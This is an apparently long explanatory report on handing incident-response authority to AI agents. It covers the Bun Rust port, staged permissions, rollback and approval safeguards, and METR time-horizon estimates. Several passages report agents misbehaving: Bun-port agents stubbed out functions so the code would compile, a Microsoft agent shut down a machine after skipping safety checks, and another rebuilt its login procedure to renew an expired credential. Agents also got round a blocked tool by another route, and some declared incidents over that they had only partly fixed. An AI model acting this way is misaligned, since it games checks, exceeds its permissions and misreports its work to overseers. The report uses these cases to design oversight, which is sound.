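People usually reply that drills can preserve the skills. Aviation requires pilots to spend time in simulators and to fly parts of some flights by hand. Bird thinks on-call engineers need something similar, but he doubts it will work as well. An engine failure is much the same each time, while real incidents rarely repeat, and the agent's weaknesses change with every upgrade. Engineers also have nothing as good as a flight simulator. Bird works for PagerDuty, which sells on-call software and an incident agent, and he presents its tools for studying past incidents as the beginning of such a simulator.

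The fault-injection software that researchers use to test agents could also train people. It can break a copy of the checkout in hundreds of ways, and the engineer can practise on the faults the agent failed to repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues object to wasting time on manual skills nobody needs any more, and this training would avoid that. Bird suggests starting with an honest list of what the team could still do if its tools failed, then rehearsing the incident it fears most.

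### Estimating what reviewers miss

A team can also test its code review. When reviewers find 21 defects, nobody knows whether that is nearly all of them or half. The team can estimate the share found by defect seeding, in which someone who isn't reviewing the code plants defects in it, keeps a secret list, and counts how many of them the reviewers find.

Suppose the shop plants 20 defects, such as a database connection that never closes. The reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%, along with 21 real defects. If they found the same share of the real defects, then 21 is 70% of the total:

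estimated real defects = 21 × 20 / 14 = 30

That leaves an estimated nine real defects that the reviewers missed.

The calculation assumes that planted and real defects are equally easy to find. If the planted ones were easier to find, and the reviewers found only half of the real ones, there were 42 real defects and they missed 21. The shop can make the assumption more plausible by copying defects from its own past incidents, including those caused by missing lines. Asking an AI model to invent defects is riskier, because the same model might later spot them unusually easily.

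Twenty planted defects also give only a rough estimate. Finding 14 of them is consistent with a true detection rate between about 46% and 88%, which would put the number of real defects between about 24 and 46. That is precise enough to reveal a review process that misses half of all defects, but not to choose between two reviewers who found 14 and 15.

The owner should warn the team that she will plant defects from time to time without saying when, since people read more carefully when they expect a trick. Somebody has to remove every defect afterwards. The safest place to plant them is a branch that the team can't deploy.

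A similar calculation works without planting defects if two reviewers check the same code separately. Suppose a person finds 15 defects and an AI reviewer finds 12, with six in common. The AI found six of the person's 15, or 40%. If its 12 are also 40% of all the defects, there are 30 in total. The two reviewers found 21 between them, so they would have missed nine.

This version assumes that the two reviewers' findings are independent, which would be a serious mistake for two copies of one model. If each copy finds 12 defects and 11 are the same, the formula estimates a total of about 13. That suggests the copies have found everything, even though there could be 17 more defects that neither can detect.

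### What Bun's tests could vouch for

In May 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, so quickly that no one could have reviewed all the new code. The decision to accept the rewrite depended heavily on tests. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by its creator, Sumner (2026). It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. Sumner decided to translate the whole program into Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

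Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the writing copy's reasoning.

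Sumner supervised by watching for repeated mistakes and changing the instructions that had led to them. When he wanted the code to compile, some copies got it to compile by replacing the troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

The port took 11 days and added just over a million lines. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour for ten hours a day would need about 100 days to read that much. Sumner read a lot of it and checked that the reviewing copies were catching differences from the original. He merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's tests. On one version of Linux, the 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

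These tests were good evidence because they already existed for the old version. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests can run on both versions. If the agents had written new tests along with the new code, they could have built the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code.

This advantage disappears if somebody changes the tests to suit the new code. Sumner says he skipped and deleted none, but critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* said some had been edited so the Rust version would pass. Edits can be legitimate, as with an old test that passed only if Bun gave up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. It failed because the Rust version needed less memory and could read the file. A team that relies on old tests should still have a person read every change to them, which is far less work than reading a million lines of code.

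By July, Sumner had counted 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Among them were:

- Bun stopped updating some web pages while developers edited them. The Zig code did a necessary step inside a check, and Rust leaves that kind of check out of released software.
- Bun could store only 270,272 long file names, down from 8.4 million, because the agents had left a placeholder in the code. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.
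- Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte.

The tests evidently didn't cover these conditions. Passing the tests showed that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases someone had thought to check, including any where the old behavior was wrong. The agents also copied an existing off-by-one error, which became reachable only when they lowered the limit on file names.

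Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says that Bun's code was poor long before AI wrote any of it, and complains of "abuse of assertions" (assertions are checks inside the code). He writes for the Zig team, which had just lost a prominent user, but Sumner's own example of a necessary step hidden inside a check fits the complaint.

The first results from real use were good. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't publicly available yet. This confirms that Anthropic was using the new version, but it doesn't show how well it worked.

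Prisma, a company with no part in the port, provides stronger evidence. It pauses its customers' servers when they are idle. With the old Bun, a server that woke up still counted its dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who tested the Rust version on the same failures and said it handled them "perfectly". Prisma chose failures that had caused it trouble, so its test is more relevant to its own service than Bun's 60,624 tests.

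The public release took longer. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but it appeared on 20 August. Piirainen lists the missed dates in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* and calls the gap between stable releases the longest since 2022. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), report more than 2,900 fixes since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, an older program that Bun aims to replace. Those figures include all the work since 1.3, so they don't measure the port alone. The same is true of the 166 issues that Sumner (2026) reported fixing in *Bun v1.4.3* in October.

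Some users' programs broke when they upgraded Bun. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026) describes moving two small projects to the new version in November, which required four fixes. One command used to return all the data waiting to be read but now returns one piece at a time, so a program could miss the rest. Bun publishes a list of deliberate changes, and these four may not be translation errors. A shop that ran its checkout on Bun could lose orders either way. Bun's tests don't check the shop's own code, so the shop needs its own tests before any upgrade.

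The Bun team has since added a way to find faults that nobody thought to test for. Software runs day and night, feeding unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. By July, it had done this 100 billion times, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Whether people still understand the code is a separate question. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one, because the agents translated it so closely. That is plausible for the code he merged in May, but the code has changed a lot since then. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Bun's bot and 790 by Sumner in one month, along with more than 5,000 open pull requests. The explanation test would show whether the team has kept up. Some developers have left, and OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two forks that continue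 from the old Zig code. One, Buz, aims to pass all the new tests that the Rust version passes.

### DORA's seven capabilities

A good set of tests made Bun's port possible, and other teams may also need certain practices before AI helps them. DORA chose 15 candidate practices based on 78 interviews, expert advice and its earlier research. It then used its 2025 survey to check whether the difference between people who used more AI and people who used less was larger when each practice was strong. Seven of the 15 practices met this criterion.

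| Capability | What it involves | What people who used more AI reported when it was strong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear AI policy | Staff know which tools they may use | A bigger gain in individual effectiveness and organisational performance, less friction and, less certainly, a bigger gain in throughput |
| Healthy data | The company's data is accurate, easy to reach and not split up | A bigger gain in organisational performance |
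| AI access to internal data | AI tools can use company information | A bigger gain in individual effectiveness and code quality |
| Strong version control | People save their work often and use rollbacks | A bigger gain in individual effectiveness (with frequent saving) and team performance (with frequent rollbacks) |
| Small batches | Each change and release is small | A bigger gain in product performance and less friction, but a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
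| Focus on users | The users' experience comes first | A gain in team performance |
| Good internal platform | Teams share well-made tools and services | A bigger gain in organisational performance, but more friction |

The most striking result is for user focus. Where it was weak, people who used more AI reported worse team performance, rather than just smaller gains. This may be because AI helps a team that is building the wrong thing to build more of it.

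None of the seven results concerns instability, so the model doesn't show that any of these practices reduces it. DORA says that relying on rollbacks doesn't reduce instability, and suspects that rollbacks help teams recover from the larger changes that AI produces. The seven capabilities are therefore better evidence that a team gets value from AI than that it can keep a checkout running.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The same people rated their team's practices and its results, so someone who liked their employer might have rated both highly. The 15 candidates and ten outcomes also gave 150 possible combinations, and a few could look convincing by chance. DORA plans to keep testing the model.

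DORA's score for one capability, having a clear AI policy, may partly reflect whether the policy favors AI. DORA says it measured how clear the policy was, whatever the policy said. But two of the four questions asked whether the company expected people to use AI and whether it supported experiments. A company that clearly banned AI would have scored badly on both.

### Ladders of AI adoption

Some engineers describe progress with AI as a ladder. On Google's scale from L0 to L4, an agent moves up as it needs less approval. Bird expects agents to take over the first two parts of PagerDuty's slogan, "Code It, Ship It, Own It", while people keep the third. PagerDuty itself is still at an early stage by that measure, because it doesn't yet let agents ship code. Osmani's "ladder of agency" rises from pointing out a problem, through investigating it and recommending a fix, to resolving it. He puts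 the judgement that a problem isn't worth fixing near the top.

Ladders like Google's rank teams by how much they delegate, not by how reliable the results are. Suppose one company lets its agent repair the checkout without approval but fails all four tests, while another requires approval and passes them. The first company ranks higher on Google's scale even though the second is much safer to buy from. DORA's survey is consistent with this, since the people who relied on AI most reported more instability.

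The objection is weaker against Osmani's ladder, because deciding to leave a problem alone takes judgement but no extra delegation. A high position on Google's scale can also be a sign of maturity if the team has held it for a year without losing more orders. But then the evidence is the year of results, which a team that delegated less could also have produced.

DORA sorts teams into seven profiles, from "harmonious high-achievers" to "legacy bottleneck", based on their delivery results and how much burnout and friction people report, rather than on how much work they delegate to agents. These measures are still people's opinions of their own teams, but they include instability. A team whose agents took on more work while its releases failed more often could therefore move up Google's scale but into a worse DORA profile.

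## Handing over authority in stages

The shop's owner can give an agent a little authority over the checkout, review the results, and then extend that authority or take it back. The table shows one way to do this. It combines Google's levels with a plan in LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), by an engineer who spent two years building diagnostic agents at a large technology company.

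| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to start | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Read alerts and logs, and write proposals that the on-call engineer doesn't see | An engineer tries to change something with the agent's credentials and fails | The agent sends company data outside or finds a way to change something |
| Recommend | Show the on-call engineer a diagnosis and a proposed action | Over at least 30 days, enough of its proposals turn out to be right, by a standard the owner set beforehand | Engineers restore service more slowly with its advice than without it |
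| Act after approval | Carry out an action once a person approves it | Its advice has helped in real incidents, and engineers reject the bad proposals that the team plants as a test | It does anything other than what the person approved |
| Act alone | Carry out reversible actions on a list | It has a long record of approved actions of the same type without harm, and the safeguards worked when the team tested them | One harmful action, one attempt to go beyond the list, or a new model |
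| Run a small service | Decide on releases and repairs for that service | The service met its SLO for several months while the agent acted alone, and engineers can still take over | The service uses up its error budget or loses any data |

Each permission covers one type of action, so the same agent might restart servers without approval but only make recommendations about the database. LeadDev's engineer also wants the team that owns a system to agree to each type of automatic repair. Before granting a permission, the owner should write down what would end it, because a team that relies on an agent may excuse its mistakes. When an agent's model is replaced, the agent can regain its permissions fairly quickly if it passes the old tests and then does well for a while when its actions need approval.

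The agent should first run a service whose failure does little harm, such as the panel that suggests other products. The owner could let the agent release new versions until it has used half of the error budget, then allow only repairs, and require approval for everything once the budget runs out. But an agent can meet an availability target by never releasing anything, so somebody still has to decide which improvements the service needs. The budget also doesn't measure lost data, so data loss would end the agent's permission even if some of the budget remains.

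### Checking proposals before anyone relies on them

While the agent only watches, the team can compare the agent's proposals with what the engineers did. Hiding the proposals from the engineers makes the comparison fairer, because an engineer who sees the agent's diagnosis might adopt it.

Thirty days would give the shop only about four outages, so it should also replay old ones. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz, chief executive of the incident software company iLert, says the company records its agent's live investigations, including every query and answer, and tests new versions on the recordings. A recording may not contain the answer to a query the earlier version never made, so a new version that investigates differently could do worse on the recording than on a live system.

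The engineers' decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging an agent's proposals. In the voucher outage, the engineer started a rollback 20 minutes after orders began to fail. An agent that proposed switching off the vouchers after four minutes would have disagreed with her, but its proposal would have been better. The shop should therefore judge proposals against what the postmortem found.

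Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar precaution at Google. Software labels many past incidents, experts verify some of the labels, and Google uses the verified ones to estimate how inaccurate the rest are. In the scoring, a proposal to "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the right program and version.

Getting people to verify the answers is difficult. iLert asks users to mark each diagnosis as right or wrong, but Yildiz says they don't, so the company knows how quickly its agent finishes but can't measure well how often it is right. At Google, when an engineer declares an incident over, the software suggests which action ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. The shop could add the same question to the form its engineers fill in to close an incident.

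Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the manual for its Azure SRE Agent, suggests a quicker route to unattended work. Customers watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the patterns they always approve. But a team with four outages a month might have approved a pattern only twice by then. Approval shows only that an engineer agreed with an action, not that it helped. It would be safer to count the actions that worked and use the rule of three to decide how many are enough.

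### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

When the owner decides what the agent may do alone, the action's reversibility and blast radius matter most. The table shows both for four actions at the shop.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Blast radius | Reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a checkout server | It is back within minutes, though orders in progress may fail | One server in ten | Alone, one server at a time |
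| Change a setting | Usually, by restoring the old value | Every server that uses the setting | Alone for listed settings within fixed limits, otherwise with approval |
| Migrate the database, which changes how it stores orders | Easily only until new orders arrive in the new form | All orders, old and new | With approval, after a rehearsal on a copy |
| Delete order records | Only from a backup | Every record the command matches | None |

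A command's risk depends on what it affects and when it runs, not only on its name. Restarting one of ten servers is a small repair, but restarting all ten at once causes an outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that directing traffic away from a group of machines may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk when the region is at its busiest. LeadDev's engineer would let an agent restart a non-critical service at 03:00, but would always require approval for a change to a production firewall, however confident the agent was.

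Microsoft adds that an agent's authority to act should depend on the quality of its evidence. Its agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent shut the machine down anyway, because it matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe. A better design would have separate software run the checks and refuse the shutdown if any result was missing.

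A team can also redesign an action to make it easier to undo. The shop could add a new field for the voucher discount and leave the rest of the database as it was, instead of migrating it in one step. Both versions of the checkout could then read the orders, and the team could remove the old structure weeks later, once it was sure it wouldn't need to go back. The agent could also mark records as deleted and hide them, while a separate program erased them after 30 days.

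### When the average cost is a good guide

For actions that remain risky, the owner can compare what the agent saves with what its mistakes cost. Suppose approval takes two minutes. The checkout takes $5,000 a minute, so an agent that acts without waiting saves $10,000 in a full outage. If the action is wrong 2% of the time and a mistake costs $100,000, then:

expected loss = 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000

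That is well below the $10,000 saved, so the agent should act alone. Now suppose another action also saves $10,000 and is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but a mistake costs $5 million:

expected loss = 0.005 × $5,000,000 = $25,000

This action should wait for approval, even though the agent gets it wrong a quarter as often. The agent's error rate would have to fall to about 0.2% to break even, and showing this would take about 1,500 consecutive actions without a mistake, according to the rule of three.

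These figures are right only if the approver would have stopped every mistake. If the approver would have caught only half, removing approval adds half the expected loss, or $1,000 for the cheaper mistake and $12,500 for the expensive one. The expensive action still fails the test, but narrowly.

Expected loss is a poor guide when one mistake could close the business. Suppose the agent improves until it gets the $5 million action wrong only 0.1% of the time. The expected loss is then $5,000, so the action passes the test. If the agent takes it 48 times a year, the shop gains $240,000 a year on average. But if the shop has only $2 million, the first mistake bankrupts it, and it never collects the savings from later years. The chance of bankruptcy is 4.7% in one year and 38% in ten. A large cloud company could survive the loss and might reasonably accept the same odds.

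The calculation also depends on the agent's error rate, which the shop can't measure well. The action passes at an error rate of 0.1% but fails badly at 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, an agent would have a 79% chance of getting through its first 48 actions without a mistake.

The owner should therefore decide how large a loss the shop could survive, and not let the agent act alone whenever a mistake could cost more than that, however unlikely the mistake seems. She can judge all other actions by their average cost. Limiting the damage from a mistake is often easier than preventing it. If a good backup cuts the damage from $5 million to $100,000, an error rate of 0.5% costs an average of only $500 per action.

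### Putting safeguards around a release

Suppose the agent now has permission to deploy new versions of the checkout and is about to deploy the faulty voucher release. Several safeguards can limit the damage.

The agent's credentials should let it deploy to the checkout servers and do nothing else. Google gives its agents identities separate from its engineers' and grants them access only when a task requires it. Amazon's Kiro, by contrast, had the same permissions as the engineers using it. In December 2026, AWS announced a service that gives every agent its own identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026).

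Microsoft found that a short-lived credential wasn't enough to limit an agent's access. During an early test, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later. Microsoft now puts only a placeholder in the agent's workspace. Software outside the workspace replaces it with a real credential that works for one request to one destination, so the agent never holds the real credential.

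Microsoft also limits the agent to the authority of the person using it. Otherwise, a trainee who can't change the payment settings could ask the agent to change them for her.

Before the release, the shop copies its orders to a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open, a precaution PocketOS lacked. With hourly copies, the shop can lose at most an hour of orders, about 6,000, and the payment company's records should help reconstruct those.

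The next stage is a trial run. Google requires any tool that its agents use in production to offer a "dry run", which predicts what an action would change without changing it. A dry run would show that the agent was about to deploy to all ten servers instead of one, but the team would still need its load test to find the connection leak. For database changes, AWS has a preview feature that gives agents an isolated version of a production database with the sensitive data masked, as MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports.

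The agent then deploys to one server in ten and waits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fixed waiting periods to become a bottleneck as AI produces more changes, and they want software that can assess a new version's health much faster. Such software might detect a rise in the number of open database connections. But it couldn't detect a fault that appears only during a nightly job until that job runs, so some releases will still need a long wait.

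After ten minutes, the new version starts rejecting orders. A separate program compares the new version's error rate with that of the other nine servers and starts a rollback. If the program reacts within two minutes and the rollback takes four, as it did before, the shop loses 60 orders instead of 960. The agent shouldn't be able to change the error rate that triggers the rollback, because raising it could keep a bad release running.

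Limits on actions stop the agent from trying the same thing again and again. The shop might allow three deployments an hour and then page an engineer. At Google, agents send their requests to a separate control program, which checks that an incident is open, no other action conflicts with the request, and enough capacity will remain. The program applies the same safety rules to people. If the risk looks unusually high, it requires approval for an action that would otherwise run unattended. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with a "Red Button".

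Delta Air Lines has built a similar switch, which MarketBeat says can cut off an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. That would help against a long series of bad actions, but it might not stop a single fast one, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

Finally, the shop needs logs that the agent can't edit. AWS keeps a journal of its operations agent's reasoning and actions, and CloudTrail, its general logging service, also records the agent's activity. The shop can use such logs to find which orders need repair and whether the agent has done something for which it should lose a permission, though logs don't prevent damage.

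Any of these safeguards can have gaps. Microsoft blocked an action in one tool and then found that the agent could get the same result another way. So when the shop's team tests a safeguard, it should try every way it can think of to get the forbidden result, not just the obvious command.

AWS claims that mathematical proof can replace much of this testing. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight, a preview service that turns a company's instructions into enforced rules and uses automated reasoning to prove that agents will stay within them. According to AWS, a company then has to test each rule only once. That could remove some gaps, but a proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to write. For example, a rule against deleting orders wouldn't stop an agent from deploying a release that failed to save them.

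### What operators let agents do today

Many companies now sell or use agents that investigate incidents without human help. Fewer say their agents carry out repairs, and the evidence for unattended repair is thin. Nearly all the figures come from vendors or from companies describing their own tools.

Google has a read-only agent that gathers evidence when an alert arrives, usually within about two minutes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that suggesting a likely cause to the engineer reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Another tool, which builds a dashboard for each incident, reduced that time by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports. The 10% figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an experiment that compared incidents with and without the suggestion. Both figures are Google's own, and in both cases people still made the repair.

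AWS also sells an agent that investigates incidents, DevOps Agent, which became generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent responds to an alert by looking for the root cause and proposing a plan, which includes steps to check that the fix worked and to undo it. AWS claims that the agent reduces the time to resolve an incident "from hours to minutes". In AWS's own demonstration, the agent took four minutes, not including the repair, to trace a rise in errors to a recent deployment. It then recommended either a rollback or more database capacity. MarketBeat reports that in December AWS introduced a successor, Ops Agent, which can also review changes before they reach production.

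iLert's agent can suggest a rollback or more memory for a failing program, and an engineer can approve the repair with one click. This works only if the customer has allowed the agent to make changes, but iLert advises customers to give it read-only access. Yildiz told SE Radio that iLert also has demonstrations in which the agent does everything alone, but that the company warns viewers not to try this themselves. He plans to let customers approve whole classes of action in advance once iLert has enough data.

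Google's AI Operator is the clearest example of unattended repair, though only for minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't give its success rate or say how many repairs it made without approval.

Microsoft's accounts are hard to reconcile. In *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, AbdulAziz (2026) says the agent "handled autonomously" more than 35,000 incidents inside Microsoft in nine months, and that one product group now mitigates incidents in 3 minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours for people alone. But Microsoft's engineers describe a production rule under which the agent can read freely, must wait for approval before it changes anything, and can't delete anything. If that rule applied to the 35,000 incidents, "handled" must often have meant investigating them or preparing a repair for a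 person to approve.

The comparison of 3 minutes with 40.5 hours is also weak evidence. AbdulAziz doesn't say whether the agent and the people handled similar incidents, and a few incidents that lasted weeks could account for much of the 40.5-hour average.

Microsoft's customers can let an AI agent make repairs unattended, and might do so by accident. *Run Modes* recommends that people approve actions in production incidents, and a new agent asks for approval by default. But a new incident response plan lets the agent act alone unless the customer changes the setting. Even with approval switched on, the agent can send emails and post messages without asking, because approval covers only changes to the infrastructure. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* adds that the agent can do anything a person can do with Azure's command-line tool. A customer should therefore check both the setting and the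 agent's permissions before connecting the agent to a live service.

Unattended repair still seems uncommon. LeadDev's engineer says most of the organisations he has worked with let agents only watch or recommend. The chief executive of Resolve AI, which sells agents for this work, predicted in Grafana Labs' *The rise of agentic AI in production* (2026) that agents would resolve perhaps most incidents automatically by the end of the year. None of these operators has published figures showing this.

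### Whether approval is worth the wait

Wheatley reports that some users think waiting for people defeats the purpose of automation. Microsoft's engineers partly agree. They write that if a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system "one click at a time". At the shop, waiting two minutes in each of 48 full outages would cost $480,000 a year in sales.

Requiring approval may not achieve much. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, and an engineer who has just woken up may approve a rollback because the agent sounds confident. The team would then wait for approval without getting a real check.

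A system's owner can approve types of action in advance. On a weekday afternoon, she and her engineers can look at the last 50 rollbacks, decide which kinds are safe, and set the limits. They have more time and better evidence than someone reading an approval request at 03:00. A person still makes the decision and can answer for it. This saves no time in an unfamiliar incident, because nobody will have approved the right action beforehand.

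The team can also test whether approval works by planting bad proposals during drills, much as it plants defects to test code review. If engineers approve eight out of ten of them, approval is a formality. Requests may need to show more clearly what the action will affect, what evidence supports it, and how to undo it. If engineers still approve most of the bad proposals after that change, the team should rely on technical limits and stop counting approval as a safeguard.

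Microsoft wants separate software to assess the risk of each action and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This would leave engineers with fewer requests and more time for each. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. If the assessor is an AI model, it may misjudge the same cases the agent does.

The harm caused by waiting is a strong argument against requiring approval for urgent actions that are easy to undo, such as rolling back a release. The argument is much weaker for migrations and deletions, which can usually wait until morning. The hardest cases are both urgent and irreversible. If the database's disk fills up at 03:00, deleting old records might be the fastest way to get the checkout working again. The shop can avoid that choice by setting aside spare storage beforehand and letting the agent add it without approval.

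## How fast the gap is closing

The right limits for an agent depend on how good it is, and models are improving quickly. The best-known measure of their progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

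### How METR measures progress

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test of more than a hundred tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid experienced professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It gives each model six attempts at each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this is a logistic curve based on the logarithm of that time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from two to four.

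In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's May estimate of the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, although Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at about four hours.

These estimates are rough. METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better evidence than any single horizon.

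### The horizon at high reliability

The shop needs an agent that ends 98.4% of outages, so a 50% horizon is of little use. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data for 95% or 99% horizons. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A rough calculation can extend the curve. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With Naam's figure, a task a quarter as long (four hours instead of 16) has four times the odds of success. If that pattern continued, odds of 99 to 1 would require a task 99 times shorter than 16 hours, or about ten minutes. In general:

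horizon at success rate p = 16 hours × ((1 − p)/p)^k

Here k = ln(16/h)/ln(4), where h is the 80% horizon in hours. Naam's figure of four hours gives k = 1, and a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes gives k = 1.18.

| Success rate | Horizon, if the 80% figure is 4 hours | Horizon, if it is 3 hours 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 98.4% (the shop's requirement) | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |
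| 99% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 58 seconds | 16 seconds |

The last three rows extrapolate far beyond the data and could be badly wrong. They treat 16 hours as exact, when it is a lower bound, and assume that the curve keeps its shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Four of the six extrapolated values fall in that range. A model that fails 3% of 30-minute tasks may fail nearly as many 2-minute tasks, so its 99% horizon could be only seconds, while a model that fails 1% of 30-minute tasks has a 99% horizon of half an hour.

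### Why a long horizon isn't ownership

The shop's engineer worked on the voucher outage for 18 minutes, from reaching her desk until the errors stopped. On the same curve, Claude Mythos Preview would succeed at about 97% or 98% of coding tasks of that length. Yet in tests by Fu and colleagues, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra repaired a live system in only about 60% of attempts. The comparison is loose because they deliberately chose difficult tasks and didn't time people on them. It still suggests that incidents are hard for reasons other than how long they take.

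METR's tasks leave out some of those reasons. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work: none involves other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. At a live checkout, one wrong command can delete the orders. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so the human completion times resemble those of a new employee or a freelance contractor. An engineer who has run the checkout for years may do the same work much faster.

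METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Running a service is mostly many short jobs with long waits between them, so a month in charge of the checkout isn't a 720-hour task. Part of the difficulty is noticing that something needs doing, whereas METR's tasks start with clear instructions.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. On tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was therefore as predictable as the agent that the shop could plan around on about two-thirds of these tasks, and erratic on the others.

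### The case for rapid progress

Horizons have doubled about every four months, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. If so, the 99.9% horizon in the table would grow from 16 seconds to an hour some time in 2028. This projection would apply only to coding tasks like METR's.

Progress may also be speeding up. After investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real gains (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders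 can't check the conclusion properly.

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the gains in coding, could also improve incident repair. Developers reward a model's successful attempts, which works best when a program can check the result, and a program can check whether a broken checkout is taking orders again. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) suggests using its measurements of overlapping faults to train agents. Agents might get much better at repairs once developers train them on enough broken systems.

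Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, thinks software will eventually operate itself, and he is building a product for this. He argues that teams limit their alerts because waking an engineer is disruptive. An agent can investigate without disturbing anyone, so it could run thousands of checks, look into a queue that is only slightly longer than usual, and examine every change for ways it might break the live system. It would write its own fixes and page a person only when it met something new. Engineers would still accept or reject many of the fixes, so even then the agent would not fully own the system.

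Tane says a lack of trust is holding most teams back, and that people had the same doubts a year earlier about agents submitting code. But his plan depends on agents recognising when they can't handle a problem. In tests by Fu and colleagues, agents that had only partly fixed a problem usually declared the incident over. More checks will also produce more false alarms, which do little harm while the agent only reads logs but could do more once it acts on the alarms.

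A team can test Tane's idea with little effort. He suggests giving an agent read-only access, pointing it at the noisiest alert for two weeks, and counting how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. He would post the agent's findings before anyone looks at the alert, but it would be better to hide them until the engineers have reached their own conclusions.

### What could slow it down

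An agent can become more capable without becoming dependable. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was rising much faster than reliability, and reliability still lags in newer models. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest on ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, but succeeded in all three identical runs in fewer than half of cases. Across all the models, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement.

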